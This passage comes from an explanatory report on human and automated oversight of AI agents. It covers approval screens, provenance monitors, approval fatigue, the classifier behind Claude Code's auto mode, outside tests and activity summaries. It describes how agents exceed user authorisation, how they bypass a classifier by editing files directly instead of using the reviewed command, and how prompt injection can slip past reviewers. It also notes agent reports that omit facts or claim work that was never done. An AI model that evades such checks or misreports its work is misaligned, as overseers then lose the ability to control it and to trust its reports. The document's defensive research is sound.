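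A cumulative violation is one that a reviewer can recognise only by relating the action to earlier steps. A payment to a prohibited recipient, by contrast, is a local violation, because the request itself contains the evidence.

Clearer wording in the prompt would not help. Suppose that in a second run the agent follows the instructions and `report.csv` contains only totals. The last request has the same tool, file name and recipient in both runs, so a prompt made from that request alone gives the reviewer no basis for allowing one and refusing the other. Opening the file would reveal the raw rows in the first run. But a file's contents don't always show where the data came from, and the reviewer would still need to remember what the user had prohibited.

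Zhang and colleagues measured a similar limit with hidden database changes. They prepared 38 pairs of requests that looked identical before execution, but one request in each pair would cause an extra, unapproved change. A reviewer has to treat both requests in a pair alike, so allowing the harmless one means allowing the harmful one too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the reviewer, allowed 8 harmless requests and stopped 30 harmful ones, the most it could stop after allowing 8. Checking the actual changes after execution distinguished the harmful request from the harmless one in all 38 pairs.

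### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL), that includes the missing history. The user's original instruction appears word for word at the top. The exact tool, file and recipient appear below it, next to a history of the file. A short statement describes the combined effect: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and the email would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind this statement. The screen doesn't label the action as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the instruction.

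In a November 2026 study, 80 unpaid volunteers acted as reviewers, with 20 using each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each person decided on six legitimate requests and six unsafe ones, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
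|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt with a short description | 55.0% (66 of 120) | 91.7% (110 of 120) | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| The same, plus the exact arguments | 43.3% (52 of 120) | 90.0% (108 of 120) | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Arguments, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% (39 of 120) | 87.5% (105 of 120) | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| CCL, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% (29 of 120) | 85.8% (103 of 120) | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

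The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and a higher score means more demanding work.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, but the median decision took more than twice as long. Scores on comprehension questions also rose, from 57.1% to 76.7%.

The comparison between CCL and the log is the most direct test of the new design, because both contained the same facts and differed only in how they organised them. CCL users approved 8.3 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than log users. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the estimate was 7.9 points fewer, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The interval includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that CCL prevents more unsafe approvals than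 a complete log. The evidence that CCL saves time is somewhat better. Decisions were 5.4 seconds faster, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds. Workload was about the same. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

CCL made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Users approved 7 of 30 such requests with CCL and 7 of 30 with the log, though these numbers are too small to be conclusive. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

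Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, a much higher share than in ordinary use. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests at the broker were unsafe (an invented rate) and reviewers behaved as they did in the study. With the conventional prompt, they would approve five or six of the unsafe requests and refuse about 83 legitimate ones. With CCL, they would approve two or three unsafe requests and refuse about 140 legitimate ones. Switching to CCL would therefore prevent about three more unsafe actions but add nearly 60 mistaken refusals. In practice, reviewers would probably refuse less often, because people who rarely see an unsafe request come to expect safe ones. They would then make fewer mistaken refusals but miss more unsafe requests.

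### The monitor behind the ledger

The study gave participants correct statements about each action's effect. A real application would need a program to work them out, and Hossain and colleagues tested one separately. Their monitor records the agent's calls and the effects of those calls, and never relies on the agent's own description. When the agent writes a file, the monitor assigns to it the history of everything the agent used to make it:

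L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ … ∪ L(input *k*)

L is the set of sources a file may derive from. The rule is deliberately cautious, because it keeps a source in the history even if the agent copied nothing from it. The rule alone can't settle the auditor's case, since legitimate totals also derive from the raw rows. So the monitor also checks how the agent produced the file and compares the result with the user's instruction. It returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

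On 120 test cases that contained a violation, the monitor identified 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It found 95% of the local violations (38 of 40) but only 86% of the cumulative ones (69 of 80). Without memory of earlier steps, it found only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations. It raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate cases.

The researchers then let the monitor block actions without asking anyone, including actions whose verdict was "unknown". They used two small language models as agents, each with 120 malicious and 120 legitimate runs per setting. Unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks, down from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106. The drop in unsafe actions was much larger than any difference between the approval screens, though the results come from 24 attack templates run repeatedly,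 not from attackers who could adapt freely. In a fixed set of attacks designed to evade the monitor, it detected 60 of the 80 cumulative violations.

A missed violation matters more when a person depends on the monitor. If the monitor misses the raw rows, the approval screen will contain a confident but incomplete statement, which the reviewer may trust more than a plain log. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people notice such errors.

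The monitor also needs a complete record. With part of the record missing, it detected 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. The agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks because the monitor blocked every unknown case. A shared application can easily create such gaps. If the clerk pastes restricted data into a record by hand, a monitor that follows only the agent's calls has no record of where the data came from. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a reviewer with a note of what evidence is missing, instead of blocking them automatically.

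## Approval fatigue and automated reviewers

An approval gate protects records only if the reviewer reads the requests. People who have to approve many mostly harmless actions start to pay less attention, which is called approval fatigue. The clerk might check the agent's first merge requests closely, find nothing wrong, and by mid-morning press "allow" as soon as a request appears.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer has stopped paying attention. Suppose 98 of every 100 merges the agent proposes are correct (an invented figure). A careful clerk would approve 98 and an inattentive one all 100, so their approval rates would be almost the same. Approving quickly can also be reasonable. Someone who has seen an agent correct 500 postcodes without a mistake has good grounds to trust the next correction. That trust becomes a problem when they extend it to a different kind of request,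 such as a merge, or when a rare mistake would be serious.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list signs of approval fatigue, including review time that falls while the approval rate stays level and review time that doesn't rise when the agent's actions become more complex. A falling rate of refusals is harder to interpret, because the agent may have improved. The most direct test is to plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewer catches.

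### How often people stop a dangerous command

Much of the data on approval prompts comes from Claude Code, which used to ask users by default before running most commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users do object to some requests, however. They rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed, though they may have wanted only to revise some of them.

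Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were very broad: 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which gives an agent nearly as much freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

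These figures don't show how many dangerous commands people let through, so Anthropic ran an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of its classifier, a language model that judges commands in place of the user.

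| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

Testers blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Unless the timing of the command was random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

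The testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands at the start, which is more surprising than the later decline. Turan's simulated reviewer starts out catching every dangerous action and never falls below a 20% chance of catching one, so its worst performance is better than the testers' best. If people miss 83% of dangerous commands while they are still fresh, sending them fewer requests can recover only the 12 or so percentage points lost in the decline. Better information may help more, since it reduced unsafe approvals by over 20 percentage points in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

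The 13.6% figure may understate how well people protect their own work. The testers had no projects at risk, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic was also testing its own product, on commands it describes as clearly dangerous, and did not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. The experiment is strong evidence that people approve prompts without reading them, but weaker evidence of how a clerk who knows the customers would respond.

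Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier decides. Serious harm here means harm at the level of deleting rows from a production database.

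These people worked on their own projects, but they also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site (Vorwerck, 2026), describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to checking each action by hand for work on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions contain riskier work and would show more harm even if both kinds of review were equally good. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones (an invented ratio), serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall.

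### How an automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer is a model or classifier that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the documentation for Claude Code, describes how auto mode handles each action:

1. The harness applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or send it to the person. It suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as one for all Python programs, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.
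2. Actions that only read data run immediately, and so do most edits to files in the project folder.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and calls to outside services.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for another way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the harness returns to asking the person. Auto mode resumes once the person approves the action in question.

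If nobody is available to ask, the action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. It doesn't receive tool results either, because a file or web page might contain malicious instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

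The drawback is that the classifier can't check facts. At the broker, a reviewer built this way would get the clerk's request to merge duplicates and the agent's proposed merge of customers 4018 and 4771, but not the two records, so it couldn't tell a correct merge from a wrong one. It would be more useful for stopping the agent from exporting the whole customer list.

To save time, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information again and reasons before deciding. In the tests that Anthropic published in March, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so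 few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had written "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The broker's clerk might cause the same problem by asking the agent to "tidy up" old accounts.

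By default, the classifier blocks actions such as downloading and running code, releasing software to a live system, deleting cloud storage in bulk, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Users can often lift a block by naming exactly what they want, but Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own absolute bans and require a person to approve every use of certain tools.

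The classifier also enforces limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the conversation each time. When the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's memory, it may drop the message that states the limit. Anthropic therefore recommends a "deny" rule for any limit that must hold. For the same reason, the broker's application should enforce "leave closed accounts alone" with a rule on the server.

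### From option to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. Anthropic then aimed it mainly at people who would otherwise switch approvals off, and conceded it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on those plans. A later version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in Claude Code 2.1.283 or newer.

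Anthropic improved the classifier during those months, but by August it had also switched to judging auto mode against how people typically answer prompts, a much lower standard than careful review. It still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Some users still make certain decisions themselves. Vorwerck describes an engineering manager at Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. She also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. At Gusto, the classifier blocked an action in about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May, but this figure doesn't measure how often the blocks were correct.

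### What outside tests found

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., April 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests with a clear goal but an unclear scope or level of risk. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The researchers don't see this as contradicting Anthropic's figure of 17%, because they made the requests ambiguous on purpose. The test also predates the improvements Anthropic made before August.

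Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files in the project folder. When the agent lacked the usual command for a cleanup task, it often edited the underlying files instead, with the same effect. Similarly, if the broker's reviewer in a shared application checked `merge_customers` but not `update_customer`, the agent could merge two customers without review by copying one customer's details into the other's record and blanking out the original. Among the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

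A reviewer that reads only the command may also lack the information it needs. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard cleanup command that deletes either temporary files or source code, depending on a file in the project. They tested auto mode on 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could lead to harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of them with auto mode and 19.7% without approval. In another 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these with auto mode and 71.6% without approval.

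These results may not match the product's normal performance, because the classifier ran on an OpenAI model instead of one of Anthropic's. The runs without approval also used a different harness. The researchers' own system, Caper, allows a cleaner comparison because they ran it inside Claude Code with the same agent and reviewing model. Caper runs each command in an isolated environment, gives the reviewing model a short report of what changed, and keeps or discards the result. With this report, harm on the hidden-tool tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

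The report also reduced needless refusals. Each hidden-tool task had a harmless version with the same request and command. In a separate test, the reviewing model blocked 61.8% of these harmless versions without the report and 1.0% with it. In the broker example, the reviewer would get the merged record instead of two customer numbers. The main limitation of this approach is that discarding the result can't recall a message that has left the isolated environment, so Caper has to disable outside network access while it tests a command.

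### The objection about injected instructions

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. His greater concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. The attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so a miss rate that is tolerable for the agent's own mistakes may be too high for attacks.

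Anthropic responded by commissioning a test from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. In the same test, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automated reviewer. However, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer. The models themselves therefore provided nearly all of the protection, so the test could hardly measure what the classifier added.

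Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret, and the classifier improved on those too, so it had not just memorized the examples.

Willison wants more independent confirmation. He imagines an outside software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a malicious helper program before testing. The command would look like an ordinary part of the task, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. The default block on downloading and running code might catch some such cases. But the results from Wu and colleagues support his doubt, because auto mode prevented little of the harm in their hidden-tool tasks, which have the same structure. Willison prefers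 to limit the data and tools an agent can reach. For the broker, this could mean giving the agent no way to export customer records.

Human reviewers are not a dependable fallback against attackers, who can deliberately overload them with requests.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents slowly erodes the abilities that oversight requires, whereas fatigue can pass after a break. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, which leaves the operator least prepared for the rare cases when the machine fails.

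A clerk who merges records by hand learns, for example, that a father and son at one address may share a name. After months of approving the agent's merges, the clerk may no longer think to check for this and rely instead on how convincing the agent's explanation sounds. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

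They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals could produce agents that write more confident and less informative summaries. Reviewers would then have even less reason to look closely.

The paper argues a position and reports no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence on lost skills comes from other uses of automation and AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, so it remains uncertain how quickly people lose the ability to review agents. Anthropic's tester study doesn't resolve this because it observed each person in a single session. If the argument is right, automated reviewers have a drawback that such studies don't measure. The clerk still has to decide the difficult requests, but gets less practice because the automated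 reviewer handles the routine ones.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both software and working practices. At the broker, the application could ask the clerk whether two entries belong to the same customer before showing the agent's answer. It could also occasionally plant a false merge that would change nothing if approved, and suggest a break or a different task if the clerk approves it. The employer could have clerks merge some records by hand each week, limit the length of review shifts, and stop rewarding clerks for the number of requests they clear.

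These measures have drawbacks. Tracking review times and missed errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge employees. People may also dislike software that slows them down, even when it helps them avoid mistakes. Many of the paper's proposals come from research on other systems, and no one has yet tested the full combination with agents.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to follow its plan while it is under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They answer that these help only if the reviewer still has the attention and skill to use them. Others expect better-trained models to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond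 that this relies on future advances, and that training on people's preferences can't fix the problem if those preferences come from inattentive reviewers.

### Eight tutors over three months

In a field study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) examined what regular oversight work is like for the people who do it. They followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

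The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they worked. They mainly objected that the task was repetitive and that they couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. They also disagreed about what the assistant should do, and one noticed that the same behavior had seemed wrong in one conversation and right in another.

In week nine, the researchers added five features to the interface that let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, message students, and receive responses to their comments. The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions once to reflect the tutors' earlier comments. The filter made the work more varied, and sharing conversations gave the tutors a sense of community. Seven of the eight tutors also reported a greater sense of mastery.

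But tutors still found the work repetitive and didn't know whether their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues argue that interface design couldn't solve this, because the comments had changed the assistant only once. It also couldn't resolve the disagreements about good behavior, because someone with authority over the course first had to set a standard.

The study was small, had no comparison group, and gave the tutors only about three weeks with the new features. It measured how they experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. The tutors also reviewed conversations after the fact, whereas an approval has an immediate and visible effect. Even so, the broker could easily have the same problems. Two clerks who disagree about what counts as a duplicate will give the agent inconsistent answers until a manager writes down a rule. A clerk who never learns what happened after refusing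 a merge can't tell whether the refusal was right.

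## Inboxes and summaries of agent activity

After an hour on the phone, the clerk returns to find 3,600 changes. A few need a decision, some need checking, and most need neither. Many applications show them all on one screen, although they need four different views: an inbox, a feed, an activity summary and a trace. An inbox is a queue of items that agents send for a person's decision or attention. A feed lists events in the order they happened. A trace records each step of the agent's run, including the agent's stated reasons.

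| View | Question the clerk can answer with it | Example at the broker (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | What is waiting for me? | Should customers 4018 and 4771 become one record? |
| Feed | What happened, and when? | 10:42: postcode added to customer 2206 |
| Summary | What is different now, and what looks wrong? | 120 merges, 9 of them with conflicting dates of birth |
| Trace | How did the agent arrive at this change? | The search it ran, the two records it found, and its reason for merging them |

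Approval requests and routine notices work better in separate views. An approval request in an activity feed scrolls out of sight as new events arrive, and people whose inboxes are full of routine notices learn to clear items without reading them.

Microsoft's agent feed is close to the broker's case because it is built into the business application that holds the records. Microsoft's *Supervise agents in model-driven apps with agent feed (preview)* describes a "Needs Attention" section, which works as an inbox, and a "Completed" section, which is closer to a feed. A separate panel counts the tasks that agents and people completed over the last 7, 14 or 30 days. A manager could use it to see how much work the agent does, but not whether it merged the wrong customers. Microsoft scheduled the feature's general release for 4 May 2026, according to its *Making business apps smarter with AI Copilot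 and agents in Power Apps* (2026).

### Building an inbox

LangChain's inbox grew out of an email assistant. In *UX for Agents, Part 2*, Chase (2024) described an assistant that asked its questions in Slack, a workplace chat application, and imagined replacing this with something like a customer support dashboard. Slack notifications were easy to lose once a few went unanswered, so LangChain built Agent Inbox, a separate screen that lists every open request. In *Introducing ambient agents*, Chase (2025) acknowledged that the first version sorted items only by time and couldn't show which colleague was responsible for each.

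Each inbox item should make clear what the person has to do. An "approve" item holds an action until the clerk allows, edits or refuses it. In an "answer" item, the agent asks for information it lacks, such as which of two phone numbers is current. In a "review" item, the clerk checks a change that has already taken effect. Products use these words differently. In Chase's scheme, "review" means approval before the action, whereas an agent in Microsoft's feed uses `request_review` to log work it has already finished.

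Microsoft's review items go straight to the Completed section and have no buttons, so a clerk who checks only Needs Attention would never see them. An item appears only if the agent calls a tool to create it, so an agent could fail without leaving anything in the inbox. The 2025 version of Microsoft's feed listed failed actions under "To-do". The broker's harness should likewise create an item whenever a call fails or a run stops early.

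Grouping saves time when the same decision is right for every action in the group. Forty changes that only replace "St." with "Street" can share one item. If another also alters a house number, a program that compares the old and new text can show it separately. Merges should stay separate because each depends on whether two entries belong to the same person.

It is better to sort requests by consequence first, meaning how much harm a wrong decision would do and how hard it would be to reverse, and then by deadline. Suppose the list is sorted by arrival time instead, and 12 postcode corrections arrived before a merge request that expires in five minutes (invented figures). At 33.2 seconds per decision, the clerk needs 6.6 minutes for the corrections, so the merge request expires unseen. Sorting by deadline alone would let trivial requests with short deadlines push serious ones down the list.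 The application should assign the consequence level by fixed rules and not rely on the agent's own rating.

Anthropic's *Agent view* describes a Claude Code screen for people who run several agent sessions at once. Sessions that need input or are ready for review appear at the top. The "Completed" group at the bottom combines finished, failed and stopped sessions, so a failure is easier to overlook than a request for input.

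Each item should also link to the evidence. For a merge, this means both records as the agent found them and as they are now. In Anthropic's screen, a user can answer an agent's question from a small preview panel but has to open the full session to answer a permission prompt. Opening the session takes longer, but it shows the user the agent's recent work before they decide.

### Items that nobody opens

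DBOS's *Human-in-the-Loop*, a programming example for software that saves its progress during long waits, shows that an inbox needs little code. The agent sets its status to "pending approval" and waits for a message, for days if necessary. The inbox is a list of running agents with that status. If no answer arrives in time, the program stops the agent and sets its status to "denied", just as it does after a refusal. Someone who checks the status later can't tell whether the reviewer refused the request or didn't answer in time, a problem that a separate "expired" status would solve.

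The application should handle unanswered items differently depending on their type. When an approval request expires, the records stay as they were. When nobody answers a question, the agent can skip that record and list it as unfinished. A change waiting for review has already taken effect, and letting a time limit pass doesn't make it safe, so the application should keep counting it as unchecked.

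An approval request should stay pending until somebody answers it, even if it has been read. In the inbox that OpenAgents (2026) describes, clicking a notification marks it as read, which is fine for a notice but not enough for an approval request. Reminders also help. LangChain's current product, Fleet, still has an inbox, but when its agents pause for a person, they now also post a message where the task began, for example in Slack. According to LangChain, the message links back to the agent's chat.

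Another way to keep an inbox short is to leave out runs with no findings. OpenAI's *Automations* explains that the coding agent Codex puts scheduled runs with findings in an inbox called Triage and archives the rest automatically. The risk is that a run can have no findings either because the agent found no problem or because its search failed without the agent noticing. A clerk using this filter would need to open a few archived runs from time to time.

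### One screen for 3,600 changes

Suppose the broker's job needs only 3,600 changes and so takes an hour. When it finishes, the application could show this summary, in which all figures are invented.

| Part | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Put addresses into one format, fill in missing postcodes, merge duplicates, and leave closed accounts alone |
| Changes | 2,700 addresses reformatted, 780 postcodes added, 120 pairs of records merged |
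| Not done | 160 postcodes still missing |
| Totals before and after | Customer records: 6,000 and 5,883. Insurance policies: 7,450 and 7,450. Annual premiums: £4.1 million and £4.1 million |
| Exceptions | 9 merges with conflicting dates of birth, 14 new postcodes that don't match the town, 2 changes that overwrote the clerk's own corrections |
| Sample to check | 60 merges chosen at random |

A program can calculate the totals from the data at the start and end of the run, then check whether the recorded changes explain the difference. Each of the 120 merges turns two records into one, and the clerk added three new enquiries during the hour, so the number of customer records should be 6,000 − 120 + 3 = 5,883. If the program found 5,881, it would add the two missing records to the list of exceptions. The calculation has to include the clerk's changes because the clerk and the agent work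 on the same data.

Totals are good for finding lost or duplicated records, but they can't show a serious error like a policy listed under the wrong person. Suppose an agent merges the records of a father and son who share an address and are both called R. Patel. The number of customers falls by one, as it would after a correct merge. Both men's policies move to the merged record, so the policy count and the premiums don't change. The totals look right, but the father's car insurance now appears under the son's name.

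The list of exceptions would include this merge if both records had a date of birth. If one date was missing, the clerk would have to find the mistake in the sample. The chance that a random sample includes at least one wrong change is:

1 − C(N − b, n) ÷ C(N, n)

Here N is the number of changes, b is the number of wrong ones, n is the sample size, and C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Suppose four of the 120 merges are wrong. A sample of 60 from all 3,600 changes has a 6.5% chance of including at least one of the wrong merges, because it contains two merges on average. A sample of 60 from the merges alone has a 94% chance. Either sample takes about 33 minutes to check at 33.2 seconds per change, so the clerk should spend that time on the riskiest type of change.

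A sample with no errors can still miss wrong changes. If the clerk checks n random changes and finds no errors, the clerk can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. If 60 sampled addresses are all correct, the error rate could still be as high as 5%, or 135 of the 2,700 addresses. To lower that limit to 1%, the clerk would have to check about 300 addresses, which takes 2.8 hours. The server should draw the sample after the run, since an agent that chose its own examples could favour the changes it handled well.

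### What people miss in long traces

These calculations assume that the clerk recognises a mistake on sight. Three Microsoft Research studies from February 2026 suggest that people often don't. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested 12 people in each study, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI to run three tasks at the same time: adding a pizza to a shopping cart, collecting recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 had the wrong result. One participant also ordered garlic puffs and fries with the pizza. The log listed all three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate,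 but none of them got the right answer.

Participants complained that the text and screenshots were long and repetitive, especially when they came back to a task after doing something else. So for the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a "citation" display linked a written explanation to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks. The specification took the longest to use. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did worst.

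The third study compared Magentic-UI's original display with a new one built around the specification. The new display marked each requirement with a green check, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant part of the trace.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people correctly identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
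| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but with so few participants, the interval around this gain includes zero. Accuracy was about the same. Most worryingly, people who missed an error were more confident in their mistake.

The researchers based the display's marks on the agent's trace, even where it was wrong. If the trace incorrectly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these checks contributed to the higher confidence. The new display made the agent's account easier to read but gave people no independent evidence that it was true.

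### Defects that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tested people on finished work instead of traces. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a visible defect that failed the automatic checks, and in two it had a silent defect that passed them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

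Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), with rates ranging from 8% to 75% across tasks. The researchers give no percentage for visible defects and report only that participants readily identified them. The set-up made this likely, because a comment pointed out the problem and participants couldn't submit their work until the checks passed.

People who missed a silent defect had usually done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the required checks, but the extra checks often couldn't reveal the defect. In a billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't show this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence of the silent defect in 35 cases and misread it in five of those.

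Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a silent defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained. Experience with agents made no clear difference to how many silent defects people fixed, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. The overall fix rate also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their earlier results. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the effect is uncertain.

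If the clerk recognised only 39% of the wrong merges in the sample, the chance of catching at least one of the four would fall from 94% to about 58%. This is only an illustration, because finding a coding error is a different skill from recognising that two customers were wrongly merged. A summary should name which checks were run and which weren't, rather than just state that all changes passed. For example, "new postcodes compared with towns; merges not compared with signed forms" tells the clerk what still needs checking.

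### The case for using recorded effects

An application can have the agent write the summary, or it can calculate the summary from a record of what changed. The argument for calculating it has five premises:

1. A person who has a summary checks little beyond it.
2. An agent's own account leaves out important facts and sometimes includes work the agent didn't do.
3. A person can't reliably find these faults by reading the account.
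4. The application can record what changed without relying on the agent's description.
5. A program can turn that record into counts, totals and exceptions.

The facts in a summary should come from the record. The agent can add explanations, but the screen should label them as the agent's.

The evidence that people rely on summaries comes mostly from programming. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who used spot checks and rules of thumb instead of reviewing all of their agents' work. The clerk, with 3,600 changes to review, has even less chance of reading everything.

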